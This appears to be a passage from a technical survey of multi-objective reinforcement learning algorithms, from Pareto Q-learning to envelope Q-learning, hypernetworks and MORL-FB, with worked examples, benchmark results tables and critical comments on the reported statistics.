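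The cardinality rule pools the vectors of all actions, deletes the dominated ones, and counts how many each action has left. In the example, the first action has two and the second has one, so the rule chooses the first. The Pareto rule chooses at random among all actions with at least one vector left, so it treats both actions equally.

### Following a chosen vector

After training, the user picks a vector from the start state, and the agent must act to obtain it. Choosing an undominated action in each state does not guarantee this. Suppose s is the start state and has a second action worth (3, −2). The agent takes action a, aiming for (4, −4), and reaches the next state, where the plan worth (2, −2) is undominated. Following that plan gives a total of (2, −3), which is worse on both objectives than the (3, −2) available from the start.

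The agent can avoid this problem by updating its target after each action. To obtain (4, −4), it takes action a, subtracts the average immediate reward (0, −1), and divides the remainder by the discount factor, which is 1 here. The new target is (4, −3), so the agent takes the first action in the next state. The target serves as memory, so two runs can pass through the same state with different targets and take different actions there, as the plans from White's equations sometimes require.

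### When transitions are random

If an action can lead to several states, a plan must specify what to do in each of them. In this case, Pareto Q-learning stores rewards and vector sets separately for each successor state and counts how often each one occurs. It then forms every combination of one vector per successor and averages the vectors in each combination, weighted by these frequencies. Two successors with three vectors each give nine combinations.

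For example, suppose the two successors are equally likely, their sets are {(4, −4), (2, −3), (1, −1)} and {(6, −6), (3, −2), (0, 0)}, and the immediate reward is zero. Pairing (4, −4) with (3, −2) gives an average of (3.5, −3), which dominates the (3.5, −3.5) from pairing (1, −1) with (6, −6). Two more of the nine combinations are also dominated, leaving six. One step earlier, two successors with six vectors each would give up to 36 combinations. With k successors and n vectors each, there are up to $n^k$ combinations before dominated ones are removed.

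Random transitions also make it harder to follow a vector. Van Moffaert and Nowé let the agent choose the action whose vector is closest to the target, measuring distance as the sum of the differences on all objectives. The agent can follow the wrong vector if it remembers only the average. For example, averaging (2, −3) from the first successor with (6, −6) from the second gives (4, −4.5), one of the six combinations that survive. An agent with this target that arrives in the first successor follows (4, −4) because it is closest, although the target was based on following (2, −3) there.

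*Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) cites work from 2021 for the observation that, when transitions are random, an agent that picks a vector and follows its policy using only the stored sets has difficulty at every choice of action. A similar algorithm by Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues, MPQ-learning, stores extra information with each vector, but it requires a lot of computation because it learns all deterministic optimal policies in parallel. In 2018, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz added a rule that suspends some updates to control the formation of cycles.

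An algorithm can also prune its sets by a criterion other than Pareto dominance. *Distributional multiobjective decision making* (2023) extends Pareto Q-learning to learn the whole distribution of returns for each policy and discards policies by comparing these distributions. A distribution shows how much outcomes vary between runs, which a value vector does not. The aim is to keep the sets small enough for a person to choose from.

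### Results on small tasks

Van Moffaert and Nowé tested Pareto Q-learning on three grid worlds and averaged the results over 50 runs. In the Pyramid, which they designed, the agent starts in a corner and ends the episode at one of a line of exits, whose coordinates are the two final rewards. Every other step gives a reward of about -1 on both objectives, and 5 per cent of moves are random. All three action rules came close to the hypervolume of the true front. After about a hundred episodes, the Pareto rule moved slightly ahead, because the other two kept favouring some of the undominated actions and stopped updating the rest. When the agent repeatedly followed one learned vector, its average return approached that vector.

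The second task is a version of deep sea treasure with water pressure as a third objective and treasure values that make the front convex. It involves no randomness, and the three rules performed almost identically.

The main comparison used the original deep sea treasure, which has ten Pareto-optimal routes. The baselines were scalarised Q-learning with ten evenly spaced weighted sums, the same with ten Chebyshev scores, and ten runs of a method that chooses actions by their contribution to hypervolume. Weighted sums found only the two routes at the ends of the front and reached a hypervolume of 768. Chebyshev scores reached 957, even though the Bellman update isn't valid for them. The hypervolume method ended slightly below the weighted sums. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, because weights direct each baseline run to one part of the front, but it overtook all the baselines. With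 the Pareto rule, it found all ten routes.

This is good evidence that the algorithm can find unsupported policies, but weaker evidence that it is efficient, because weighted sums could not match it on this task. The task has only 110 cells and no random transitions, so the sets stay small.

Wiering, Withagen and Drugan (2014) took another approach to the same task in *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores, estimating transition probabilities and average rewards by counting. A dynamic programming method called CON-MODP, which Wiering and de Jong proposed in 2007, then computes the Pareto-optimal policies for the learned model.

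CON-MODP backs up sets of vectors much as Pareto Q-learning does, but it keeps only stationary deterministic policies. A backup can produce a plan that takes a new action in a state now but a different one on returning to that state later. If this is the plan's only inconsistency and no other vector dominates the plan's vector, CON-MODP applies the new action on every visit and recalculates the value. Otherwise it discards the plan. This check keeps the sets smaller, but the method works only for deterministic transitions. Wiering and colleagues expect that extending it to random transitions could greatly increase the number of policies.

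They compared random exploration with a rule that always takes the action the agent has tried least often in the current state. The baseline was scalarised Q-learning with two weightings, one that counted only time and one that counted only treasure. Averaged over ten trials, the number of Pareto-optimal policies found was:

| Episodes | Scalarised Q-learning | Learned model, random exploration | Learned model, least-tried action |
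|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 500 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

After 2,000 episodes, the hypervolumes were 762, 1,055 and 1,155, the last of which is the maximum. The comparison between the two exploration rules is more informative than the comparison with the baseline, which could not have found more than two policies. In a deterministic environment, trying each action once in each state is enough to build an exact model, and the least-tried rule does this sooner. The task therefore tests exploration more than it tests CON-MODP, which takes at most a second per run.

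An algorithm can miss most of the front here and still get a respectable hypervolume. From the reference point that both studies use, 25 moves and no treasure, the two end routes out of ten give 762, which is 66 per cent of the maximum, and the furthest treasure alone accounts for 744. The 762 matches the figure from Wiering and colleagues, but Van Moffaert and Nowé report 768 for the same two routes. The difference is small, and neither paper explains it.

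### A network in place of stored sets

Pareto Q-learning needs a table with a set of vectors for every state and action. It also assumes that runs end and that the number of Pareto-optimal policies is finite. Van Moffaert and Nowé suggested fitting a curve or surface to each set, so that larger problems would not need a table. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) replaced the sets with a single trained neural network that takes the current state, a desired return vector and a desired number of remaining steps, and outputs a confidence score for each action.

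The agent learns from its past runs, treating the return it earned as the return it was meant to achieve. Suppose a run earns rewards of (0, −1) and then (4, −3). Without discounting, its return is (4, −4). In the first training example, the input is the first state, with two steps left and a desired return of (4, −4), and the correct output is the action the agent took there. In the second, the input is the second state, with one step left and a desired return of (4, −3), and the correct output is again the action taken. Predicting the action is an ordinary classification problem. In Q-learning, by contrast, the target of each update shifts as the estimates change, which often makes training neural networks unstable.

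The first runs are random, so their returns are usually poor. To improve on them, the algorithm picks an undominated return from its data and raises the target on one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of the undominated returns on that objective. If those returns are (4, −4), (2, −3) and (1, −1), the standard deviation on the first objective is about 1.2, so the algorithm could set the target to (5, −4). The network was not trained on this target, but it can often generalise from nearby ones. During the run, the agent subtracts each reward from the target, as in Pareto Q-learning's tracking. The algorithm then adds the completed run to its data, labelled with the return it actually achieved.

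The data set has a fixed size, so the algorithm has to discard runs. It favours keeping runs with returns close to the current front and penalises those whose returns are crowded together. It doesn't keep only the undominated runs, because there may be very few of them early in training, and the network would then train repeatedly on the same few policies.

Reymond and colleagues compared the method with two others that can also handle fronts of any shape. One is an evolution strategy that learns a distribution over policy parameters (MONES), and the other, the radial algorithm, trains a separate policy for each of several directions. As well as hypervolume, they report the ε-indicator, which is the largest gap between a point on the true front and the closest point found, so lower is better. These are averages over five runs:

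| Task | Measure | Pareto Conditioned Networks | Evolution strategy | Radial algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 | 17,385 | 22,437 |
| | ε-indicator | 0.039 | 0.687 | 0.667 |
| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.6 | 123.8 | 123.9 |
| | ε-indicator | 0.271 | 1.596 | 1.000 |
| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.5 | 429.1 | 466.0 |
| | ε-indicator | 0.247 | 0.660 | 0.408 |

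In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel. In Crossroad, the agent sees an intersection as an image and controls its traffic lights, trading traffic flow against waiting time. A table of vector sets would be impractical for either. On deep sea treasure, the radial algorithm found only the end routes, yet its hypervolume is 98 per cent of the best one. The ε-indicator makes the failure much clearer. (The scale differs from that of the earlier studies, so these hypervolumes cannot be compared with 1,155.)

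Reymond and colleagues also built a grid world with two to nine objectives and ran each method 20 times on each version. With up to four objectives, the evolution strategy matched or beat their network on the ε-indicator, probably because the network missed a few points on the front. With more objectives, the network was clearly better. The radial algorithm required too much computation beyond five objectives because the number of policies it has to train grows exponentially.

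The method handles only discrete actions, although Reymond and colleagues expect that predicting a number instead of a class would extend it to continuous ones. A more basic problem is that the method can mistake a lucky return for an expected one, because its training data record the returns of single runs and the selection of data favours undominated returns. If an action pays (10, 0) or (0, 0) with equal probability, the successful runs stay in the data, and a user who asks for (10, 0) gets an action worth (5, 0) on average. Pareto Q-learning avoids this error by averaging over successors, but this averaging also makes its sets grow quickly.

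### Moving between neighbouring policies

With a complete model, an algorithm can also find the Pareto front by moving along it, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* They allow stochastic policies, so the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Each corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Li and colleagues prove that two corners joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state.

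The proof uses the fact that every point on an edge is the value of a policy that blends the action probabilities of the two corner policies. If the corner policies differ in only one state, gradually changing the blend moves the value along a straight line. If they differ in several states, the value follows a curve for almost all combinations of transition probabilities and rewards, so its path cannot be an edge.

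The algorithm therefore has few candidates to check at each step:

1. Choose any positive weights and solve the weighted-sum problem once, which gives a first corner on the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from the current one in a single state, and delete the dominated ones.
3. Compute the edges and flat faces that join the current corner to the remaining policies.
4. Keep those that belong to the front, and add their other corners to the list of policies to visit.
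5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

A face belongs to the front if some set of positive weights makes every point on it optimal. With two objectives, connecting neighbouring corners by straight lines gives the whole front. With three or more, the corners alone are not enough to determine which faces belong to the front, and a corner may lie on an edge that belongs to it without lying on any full face that does.

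With 8 states and 7 actions, there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours. In tests with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three objectives, the algorithm found every face of the true Pareto front. A benchmark that first computed all undominated deterministic policies took exponentially longer as the number of actions grew.

An older method, optimistic linear support, finds only the corners. It repeatedly picks the weights that could bring the largest improvement and solves a new single-objective problem for them. Li and colleagues solve only one such problem, but they evaluate S(A − 1) neighbours at every corner, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They argue that solving takes much more computation than evaluating. But in a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, each corner has 9,000 neighbours, so their method's advantage is less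 certain.

The theory requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, which is not true of deep sea treasure. It also holds only "almost always", so it does not cover exact coincidences. These are common in hand-made grid worlds, where many moves have identical rewards and many routes have the same length.

"Exact" in the title refers to the front of stochastic policies. For the delivery robot, the algorithm would find Fast, Slow and the line between them. It would leave out Middle, so an operator who needs a fixed route would do better with Pareto Q-learning or a Pareto Conditioned Network.

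### Later work

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly aimed at good approximations because, as *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the front is extremely large in many complex problems. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for the largest gaps in the front found so far and fine-tunes the policies around them. In a doctoral dissertation, Ropke (2026) uses decomposition to extend established single-objective methods to learning the front; a later section covers the version of this idea that uses constrained subproblems. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) trains one network for the whole coverage set, as Reymond and colleagues did, but the user specifies a preference instead of a desired return. Earlier neural versions of Q-learning also took preference weights as an input.

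## Deep Q-learning with vector values

A deep Q-network replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, which takes a state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training replays random past steps from a memory and moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state. An older copy of the network computes that next-state value, so the targets stay fixed for a while.

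With several objectives, the network needs one output for every pair of action and objective. When the delivery robot picks a route, it has three actions and two objectives, so the network has six outputs. After successful training they are (10, −8) for Fast, (5, −5) for Middle and (2, 0) for Slow. To choose among them, the agent multiplies each vector by the weights and takes the action with the highest sum. With a weight of 0.6 on delivery and 0.4 on hazards, the scores are 2.8, 1 and 1.2, so the robot takes Fast. The training target uses the same rule to pick the next action but keeps the whole vector:

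$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*; \theta^-), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

where θ⁻ stands for the parameters of the older copy.

Vector values let us evaluate the learned policy under other weights. Once the network has learned (10, −8) for Fast, we can compute that route's score for any weights without another run. Finding the best policy for those weights still takes more training. If the weights are fixed, the vectors do not improve behaviour, because an ordinary network trained on the weighted reward would learn the same actions.

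The agent is also limited to supported policies, apart from learning errors. Middle's vector is among the six outputs, but no choice of weights makes the agent select it.

### Choosing which weights to train on

In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) introduced this kind of network in what they believed was the first successful use of deep reinforcement learning for multi-objective policies. They saw no clear way to combine neural networks with the set-based updates of Pareto Q-learning, so they trained a series of networks, each for one set of weights, and used optimistic linear support to choose the next weights. They called the combination Deep Optimistic Linear Support.

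The method keeps a set S of the value vectors found so far. For any weights, the best score in this set is

$$V_S^*(\mathbf{w}) = \max_{\mathbf{V}\in S}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}$$

With two objectives, each vector gives a straight line when we plot its score against the weight on the first objective, and $V_S^*$ is the height of the highest line at each weight. The corner weights are where $V_S^*$ switches from one line to another. If the convex coverage set contains a policy that S lacks, the improvement is largest at one of the corner weights, so the method only needs to train at those weights.

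A priority queue holds the untried corner weights, ordered by how much improvement each could bring. The method estimates this improvement by assuming that every earlier training run found the best policy for its weights, which limits how good an undiscovered policy can be.

Suppose the robot's Middle route is the safer version from an earlier section, worth (5, −2), which lies above the line between Fast and Slow. The method starts with the extreme weights. Training on delivery alone finds Fast, and training on hazards alone finds Slow. An undiscovered policy could then be worth at most (10, 0), which would score 5 at equal weights, where Fast and Slow both score 1. The possible improvement is 4. Training at equal weights finds Middle, with a score of 1.5, and adding it to S creates two new corners:

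| Weight on delivery | Possible improvement | What training finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet known | Fast |
| 0 | Not yet known | Slow |
| 0.5 | 4 | Middle |
| 0.545 | 0.45 | Nothing better than Fast and Middle |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Nothing better than Middle and Slow |

The queue is then empty, so the method stops after five training runs. A threshold lets the user skip corners where the possible improvement is too small to justify a run. With the original Middle, whose value is (5, −5), training at equal weights would find nothing better than Fast or Slow, and the method would stop after three runs without finding Middle.

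The estimated improvement is a true upper bound when an exact planner, or one with known error limits, solves each problem. Deep Q-learning has no known error limits, so Mossalam and colleagues use the estimate only as a guide. If one run ends with a poor policy, the estimates for later corners may be too low, and the method can skip weights where a better policy exists.

Training every network from scratch is wasteful, since similar weights on the objectives often have similar best policies. Mossalam and colleagues therefore tried starting each new network from the one trained for the closest earlier weights. Full reuse copies all its parameters. Partial reuse copies everything except the last layer, which is reset to random values. The earlier layers have learned to extract useful features of the state, while the last layer turns these features into values for one particular policy. Resetting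 it makes it easier for the network to learn a different policy.

### Tests on mountain car and deep sea treasure

Mossalam and colleagues tested the three variants (no reuse, full reuse and partial reuse) on two tasks and averaged the results over five runs. They measured error as the largest gap, over all weights, between the best scores in the true and learned convex coverage sets. They plotted these errors and described them by rank.

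In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out. The two objectives are time and fuel. Only two value vectors belong to the convex coverage set, and all three variants approximated both within the first two training runs. Partial reuse had the smallest error, but the differences were slight. Those first two runs use the extreme weights, whose best policies differ greatly, so reusing an earlier network helps little.

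The team changed the values in deep sea treasure so that the most efficient route to every treasure lies in the convex coverage set. In the original task, only two of the ten routes do. The changed task is a reasonable test of whether the method can find a larger convex coverage set, but it cannot show what the method misses, because it no longer has any unsupported routes.

One version of the task gave the network the submarine's coordinates, and another gave it an image of the grid. Training without reuse had the largest error with coordinates. With images, both reuse variants did better than training without reuse, and partial reuse was the most stable. When full reuse copied a network that already represented an optimal policy, further training made the network's value estimates noticeably worse. Partial reuse had the same problem to a lesser degree.

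With partial reuse, the error fell until about 4,000 episodes but was higher again at 10,000, which Mossalam and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Inaccurate values matter more here than in ordinary deep Q-learning, where an agent can still behave well if the best action has the highest estimated value. Optimistic linear support uses the values themselves to calculate the next corner weight, so an error in one network can cause later training to use the wrong weights.

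### One network for all weights

Training a separate network for each corner takes a lot of computation when there are many corners, and their number grows quickly with the number of objectives. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) uses a single network that takes the weights as an input alongside the state. Its output $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ estimates the value vector of the policy that is best for $\mathbf{w}$. In 2011, Castelletti and colleagues had already used preferences as an input to a learned Q-function, but without a deep network.

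Abels and colleagues studied weights on the objectives that change while the agent is still learning, as when the price of fuel rises. A single network can forget what it learned for old weights while it trains on new ones. To counter this, they train the network on each replayed step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights from earlier in training.

The replay memory causes the other difficulty. An ordinary memory discards its oldest steps first. If the robot's operator cares mostly about delivery for a month, the memory fills up with Fast trips and has no Slow trips to learn from when the weights shift towards safety. Abels and colleagues' diverse replay memory sets aside space for complete past runs with very different return vectors. When this space is full, it discards the run that adds least to the variety, so a few Slow trips remain after the month.

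They tested this on an image version of deep sea treasure and on Minecart, the mining task that Reymond and colleagues later used for Pareto Conditioned Networks. Yang and colleagues soon used a similar learner as a baseline. In their results, given below, it came close to complete coverage on an easy task and fell somewhat short on a harder one. Like Deep Optimistic Linear Support, it picks actions by a weighted sum and so learns only supported policies.

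### Envelope Q-learning

Although such a network stores values for all weights, the update for one set of weights looks only at what the network has learned for that same set. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, changed the update so that it also searches over other weights w′:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

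Suppose the network is learning for equal weights of 0.5, and its best vector for those weights in the next state is (2, 2), which scores 2. While training for a user who cares mainly about the first objective, it has found a plan worth (5, 1) from the same state. This plan scores 3 at equal weights, so the new update uses (5, 1) instead of (2, 2). If the immediate reward is (1, 0) and the discount factor is 0.9, the target changes from (2.8, 1.8) to (5.5, 0.9).

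The substitution is valid because a plan's value vector doesn't depend on which user's weights led the agent to find it. Without the substitution, the agent would have to find the same plan again for equal weights. Yang and colleagues call the method envelope Q-learning because the highest score at each set of weights traces the outer boundary, or convex envelope, of the known vectors.

The search speeds up learning without changing what the agent eventually learns. Once the network has learned the best vector for every set of weights, no vector stored under other weights can score higher, so the new update gives the same result as the old one. Envelope Q-learning therefore covers the convex coverage set but leaves out unsupported policies. Of the robot's three routes, it never finds Middle, even when it searches over all possible w′.

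#### What the convergence proof covers

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two vector-valued Q-functions by the largest difference in their scores:

$$d(\mathbf{Q}, \mathbf{Q}') = \sup_{s,\,a,\,\mathbf{w}} \left|\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{Q}'(s,a,\mathbf{w})\big)\right|$$

They prove that one exact update of all states, actions and weights multiplies this distance by at most γ. They also prove that the optimal Q-function is a fixed point, so the update leaves its scores unchanged. Repeated updates from any starting point therefore approach the optimal scores. With γ = 0.9, 22 updates are enough to reduce the distance to less than a tenth of its starting value.

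The guarantee applies to scores, and two different vectors can have the same score. At equal weights, Fast and Slow both score 1, so the distance between two Q-functions can be zero even if one stores (10, −8) where the other stores (2, 0). An operator with exactly these weights has no reason to care which route the agent takes, unless they want to know the hazard cost in advance.

A neural network performs the update only approximately. If the result of each round of training is within ε of the exact update, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The proof does not ensure that ε is small. The algorithm also cannot search over infinitely many weights, so it draws a random sample of weights for each batch and searches only that sample.

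Each replayed step can be used to train the agent on every set of weights in the sample, because the weights influence which action the agent takes but not how the environment responds to that action. Yang and colleagues took the idea from hindsight experience replay, a technique for training one agent to reach many goals.

#### Two losses

Training a network requires a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Yang and colleagues use a mixture of two:

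$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{Q}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lvert \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}\rvert$$

Here λ sets the balance between the losses and is not a Lagrange multiplier. It rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training.

If the target is (5, 1) and the network outputs (3, 3), the squared loss is 4 + 4 = 8. At equal weights both vectors score 3, so the other loss, which compares only the scores, is zero. A network trained only on the score could therefore output vectors that no policy achieves. The squared loss prevents this but is hard to minimise, because the target jumps between many separate policies as the weights vary. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with the squared loss, which brings the outputs close to achievable returns, and gradually shift to the score loss, which pulls them towards better policies. This is a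 form of homotopy optimisation, in which the solution to one problem becomes the starting point for a slightly different one.

### Results for envelope Q-learning

Yang and colleagues tested their method on four tasks, including a version of deep sea treasure in which, again, every treasure is supported. In their fruit tree task, the agent starts at the root of a binary tree and turns left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds a fruit, and the objectives are the amounts of six nutrients in it. All the reward vectors have the same magnitude, so each fruit is best for weights proportional to its nutrients. A tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, and a perfect learner would find the route to each one.

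The remaining tasks were a simulated restaurant-booking dialogue, which trades success against the number of turns, and the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, including distance, coins and deaths. The baselines were fitted Q-iteration (an older method without a deep network), optimistic linear support with a single weight-conditioned network, and a weight-conditioned network with the ordinary update. Yang and colleagues describe the last baseline as equivalent to the method of Abels and colleagues, although its replay memory samples steps with large errors more often and reuses them for many weights.

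Coverage in the table combines the share of found solutions that are optimal with the share of optimal solutions that were found. A perfect score is 1. Utility is the average score under randomly drawn weights. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Treasure: coverage | Fruit tree, depth 6: coverage | Dialogue: utility | Mario: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.639 | 0.197 | 2.17 | – |
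| Optimistic linear support, one network | 0.751 | – | 2.53 | – |
| Weight-conditioned, ordinary update | 0.989 | 0.914 | 2.38 | 162.7 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.994 | 0.987 | 2.65 | 321.2 |

Optimistic linear support has no entries for the fruit tree or Mario because finding the corner weights took too much computation with more than three objectives. Fitted Q-iteration could not handle Mario's video frames.

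The fruit tree gives the clearest evidence for the new update. Envelope Q-learning covered more of the leaves and fell short of the best possible score by 0.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.6 per cent for the ordinary update. Both methods came close to the optimum with 32 leaves and did worse with 128, but envelope Q-learning stayed ahead. On deep sea treasure, the ordinary update already did so well that there was little room for improvement.

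The results for dialogue and Mario are less certain than they look from the averages alone. Yang and colleagues report that envelope Q-learning beat the ordinary update on both with p < 0.05. But in Mario the standard deviations were 147 and 78, with only five runs per method. A two-sided t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p-values of roughly 0.07 for Mario and 0.09 for dialogue, so the claim seems to rely on a one-sided test. The true advantage in Mario could be much smaller than a factor of two.

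The trained network can also help identify an unstated preference. On a new task, the agent receives only a single score. It tries policies for different weights and moves towards the weights that bring higher scores, while the network stays fixed. In the fruit tree, where the hidden score counted one nutrient at a time, 15 episodes were usually enough to put at least three quarters of the weight on that nutrient.

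Inferring the weights was harder in Mario. After 100 episodes, the correct objective had the largest weight in three of five variants. When the hidden goal was to eliminate enemies, the agent gave coins a weight of 0.39 and enemies only 0.23. This may do little harm if the same behaviour earns both rewards, but the inferred weights are then a poor guide to what the user wants.

### Comparing whole distributions of returns

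All the methods so far compare policies by average returns. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai et al., 2023) instead compares the full distribution of return vectors across runs. Suppose each user assigns a utility to the return vector of each run and prefers more of each objective. Roughly, one policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every such user and higher for at least one.

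Two policies with the same value vector can therefore both be worth keeping. For example, neither version of the Fast route in the first section dominates the other. A user who wants to avoid disasters prefers the version that costs 8 on every trip, while a user who only wants as many harmless trips as possible prefers the one that costs 80 on one trip in ten.

Under this definition, the half-and-half mixture of Fast and Slow no longer dominates Middle if each route always has the same outcome. The mixture is better on average, but an operator who applies the margin rule to every trip still prefers Middle.

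To find such policies, Cai and colleagues generate many nonlinear utility functions and train a policy for each, with the rewards collected so far as part of the state. Because these utilities need not be weighted sums, the method can reach unsupported policies. However, the problem becomes larger, because the state carries more information and far more policies are worth keeping. A finite sample of utility functions may also miss the one that a particular user has.

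### Hypernetworks in 2025

By the middle of the 2020s, envelope Q-learning had become a baseline. Its update searches over a list of actions, which suits a game controller but not a robot whose motors can apply any force within a range. Researchers therefore turned to learners that handle continuous actions, and PD-MORL (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2023) was one of the strongest. Like envelope Q-learning, it uses one weight-conditioned network, but its update favours value vectors that point in a similar direction to the weights. An interpolator adjusts the weights to match the available solutions.

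One network for all weights has to represent very different behaviours with the same parameters. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It takes the user's weights and outputs a policy network for them. During training, the algorithm draws random weights, runs the resulting policies, and adjusts the hypernetwork to increase their weighted returns. Any standard single-objective algorithm can be used for this adjustment. For discrete actions, the paper uses a version of deep Q-learning with PD-MORL's direction term and interpolator.

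Hypernetworks can be unstable to train, so the final policy parameters are a blend:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\phi(\mathbf{w})$$

Here θ₁ is one set of parameters shared by all weights, φ(w) is the hypernetwork's output, and α is a constant chosen by trying several values on each task.

The method was tested on five simulated robots with two objectives each, using six runs per method. The table gives average hypervolumes, in units that differ between rows:

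| Robot | PD-MORL | Best of six other methods | Hypernetwork with shared parameters | Hypernetwork alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 5.41 | 4.82 | 5.36 | 1.47 |
| Half-cheetah | 5.89 | 5.77 | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| Ant | 7.48 | 6.35 | 8.63 | 1.39 |
| Swimmer | 3.21 | 2.57 | 3.22 | 2.11 |
| Hopper | 1.88 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 0.83 |

The blended method has the best average rank, but only its lead on Ant is large. It beats PD-MORL by less than 1 per cent on Half-cheetah and Swimmer, and without published standard deviations we cannot tell whether such small differences are due to chance. The hypernetwork was meant to give each user a separate policy, but without the shared parameters (last column) it does much worse than PD-MORL on every robot. Much of the method's performance therefore depends on parameters that are the same for every user.

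The hypernetwork method also has provably greater capacity than PD-MORL, meaning it can represent a wider range of functions. Greater capacity makes better policies possible but doesn't ensure that training finds them.

On the fruit tree, the hypervolumes were:

| Depth | Envelope Q-learning | PD-MORL | Hypernetwork with shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,920.58 | 6,920.58 | 6,920.58 |
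| 6 | 8,427.51 | 9,299.15 | 9,302.38 |
| 7 | 6,395.27 | 11,419.58 | 11,786.10 |

The accompanying analysis attributes the result to better exploration and says that envelope Q-learning and PD-MORL each found only one policy at depths 5 and 6. The one-policy claim is hard to reconcile with the table. No leaf dominates another, so each one adds to the hypervolume, and a single leaf cannot match the hypervolume of a large set. Yet at depth 5, all three methods' hypervolumes agree to two decimal places. Yang and colleagues also measured almost complete coverage for envelope Q-learning at depth 6. The growing gap at depth 7 is more credible evidence that the newer methods handle many policies better.

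The hypernetwork trains only on weighted sums, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. It can generate a policy for any weights without further training, but it is not designed to produce unsupported policies.

### A reward-free approach in 2026

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, April 2026) starts from reward-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent explores without any rewards and must later produce a good policy for whatever reward function it receives. A weighted sum of known objectives is one such reward function, so a method that solves this broader problem also solves the multi-objective one.

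Their method, MORL-FB, builds on the forward-backward representation that Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. An earlier section showed that a policy's value depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Let $M(s,a,s',a')$ be this frequency for action a′ in state s′ when the agent starts with action a in state s. The representation approximates the frequency as a product of two learned vectors, $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{B}(s',a')$, where z is a list of numbers that identifies the policy. Multiplying by the reward R and adding up gives

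$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M(s,a,s',a')\,R(s',a') = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\sum_{s',a'}\mathbf{B}(s',a')\,R(s',a')$$

The sum on the right depends on the reward but not on the policy. Training makes this sum the z of the best policy for that reward. Given a new reward function, the agent calculates z from stored steps and acts on the resulting Q-values without further learning.

The original method worked poorly when applied directly to several objectives. It trains on random values of z, most of which correspond to rewards that no user would ask for. Chen and colleagues instead draw random preference weights and calculate z from them. For a two-objective task, the exact z is a weighted average of one vector for each objective, so the z values for all preferences lie on a single line in a space that may have 300 dimensions. The agent would learn too little from training only on this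 line, so they estimate z from a small random batch of stored steps each time. The errors in these estimates scatter the training tasks around the line, which keeps them relevant but varied enough for the network to learn more about the environment. An additional loss trains the Q-values on the actual rewards, which a purely reward-free method does not use during training.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with two to five objectives, using five runs of 3 million steps each. It had the best or nearly the best average utility and hypervolume on all six. For this comparison they left out PD-MORL's interpolator, because training it requires a lot of extra data. They also report a separate comparison with the interpolator included, which gives PD-MORL three to five times as many training samples:

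| Task | Objectives | Utility, PD-MORL | Utility, MORL-FB | Hypervolume of MORL-FB relative to PD-MORL | Preferences where PD-MORL does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 5,620 | 7,690 | +15% | 7% |
| Walker | 2 | 2,180 | 2,230 | −21% | 56% |
| Hopper | 3 | 2,260 | 2,360 | +6% | 20% |
| Ant | 3 | 3,590 | 3,430 | about equal | 60% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 293 | 813 | +65% | 33% |
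| Humanoid | 5 | 930 | 1,110 | +5% | 43% |

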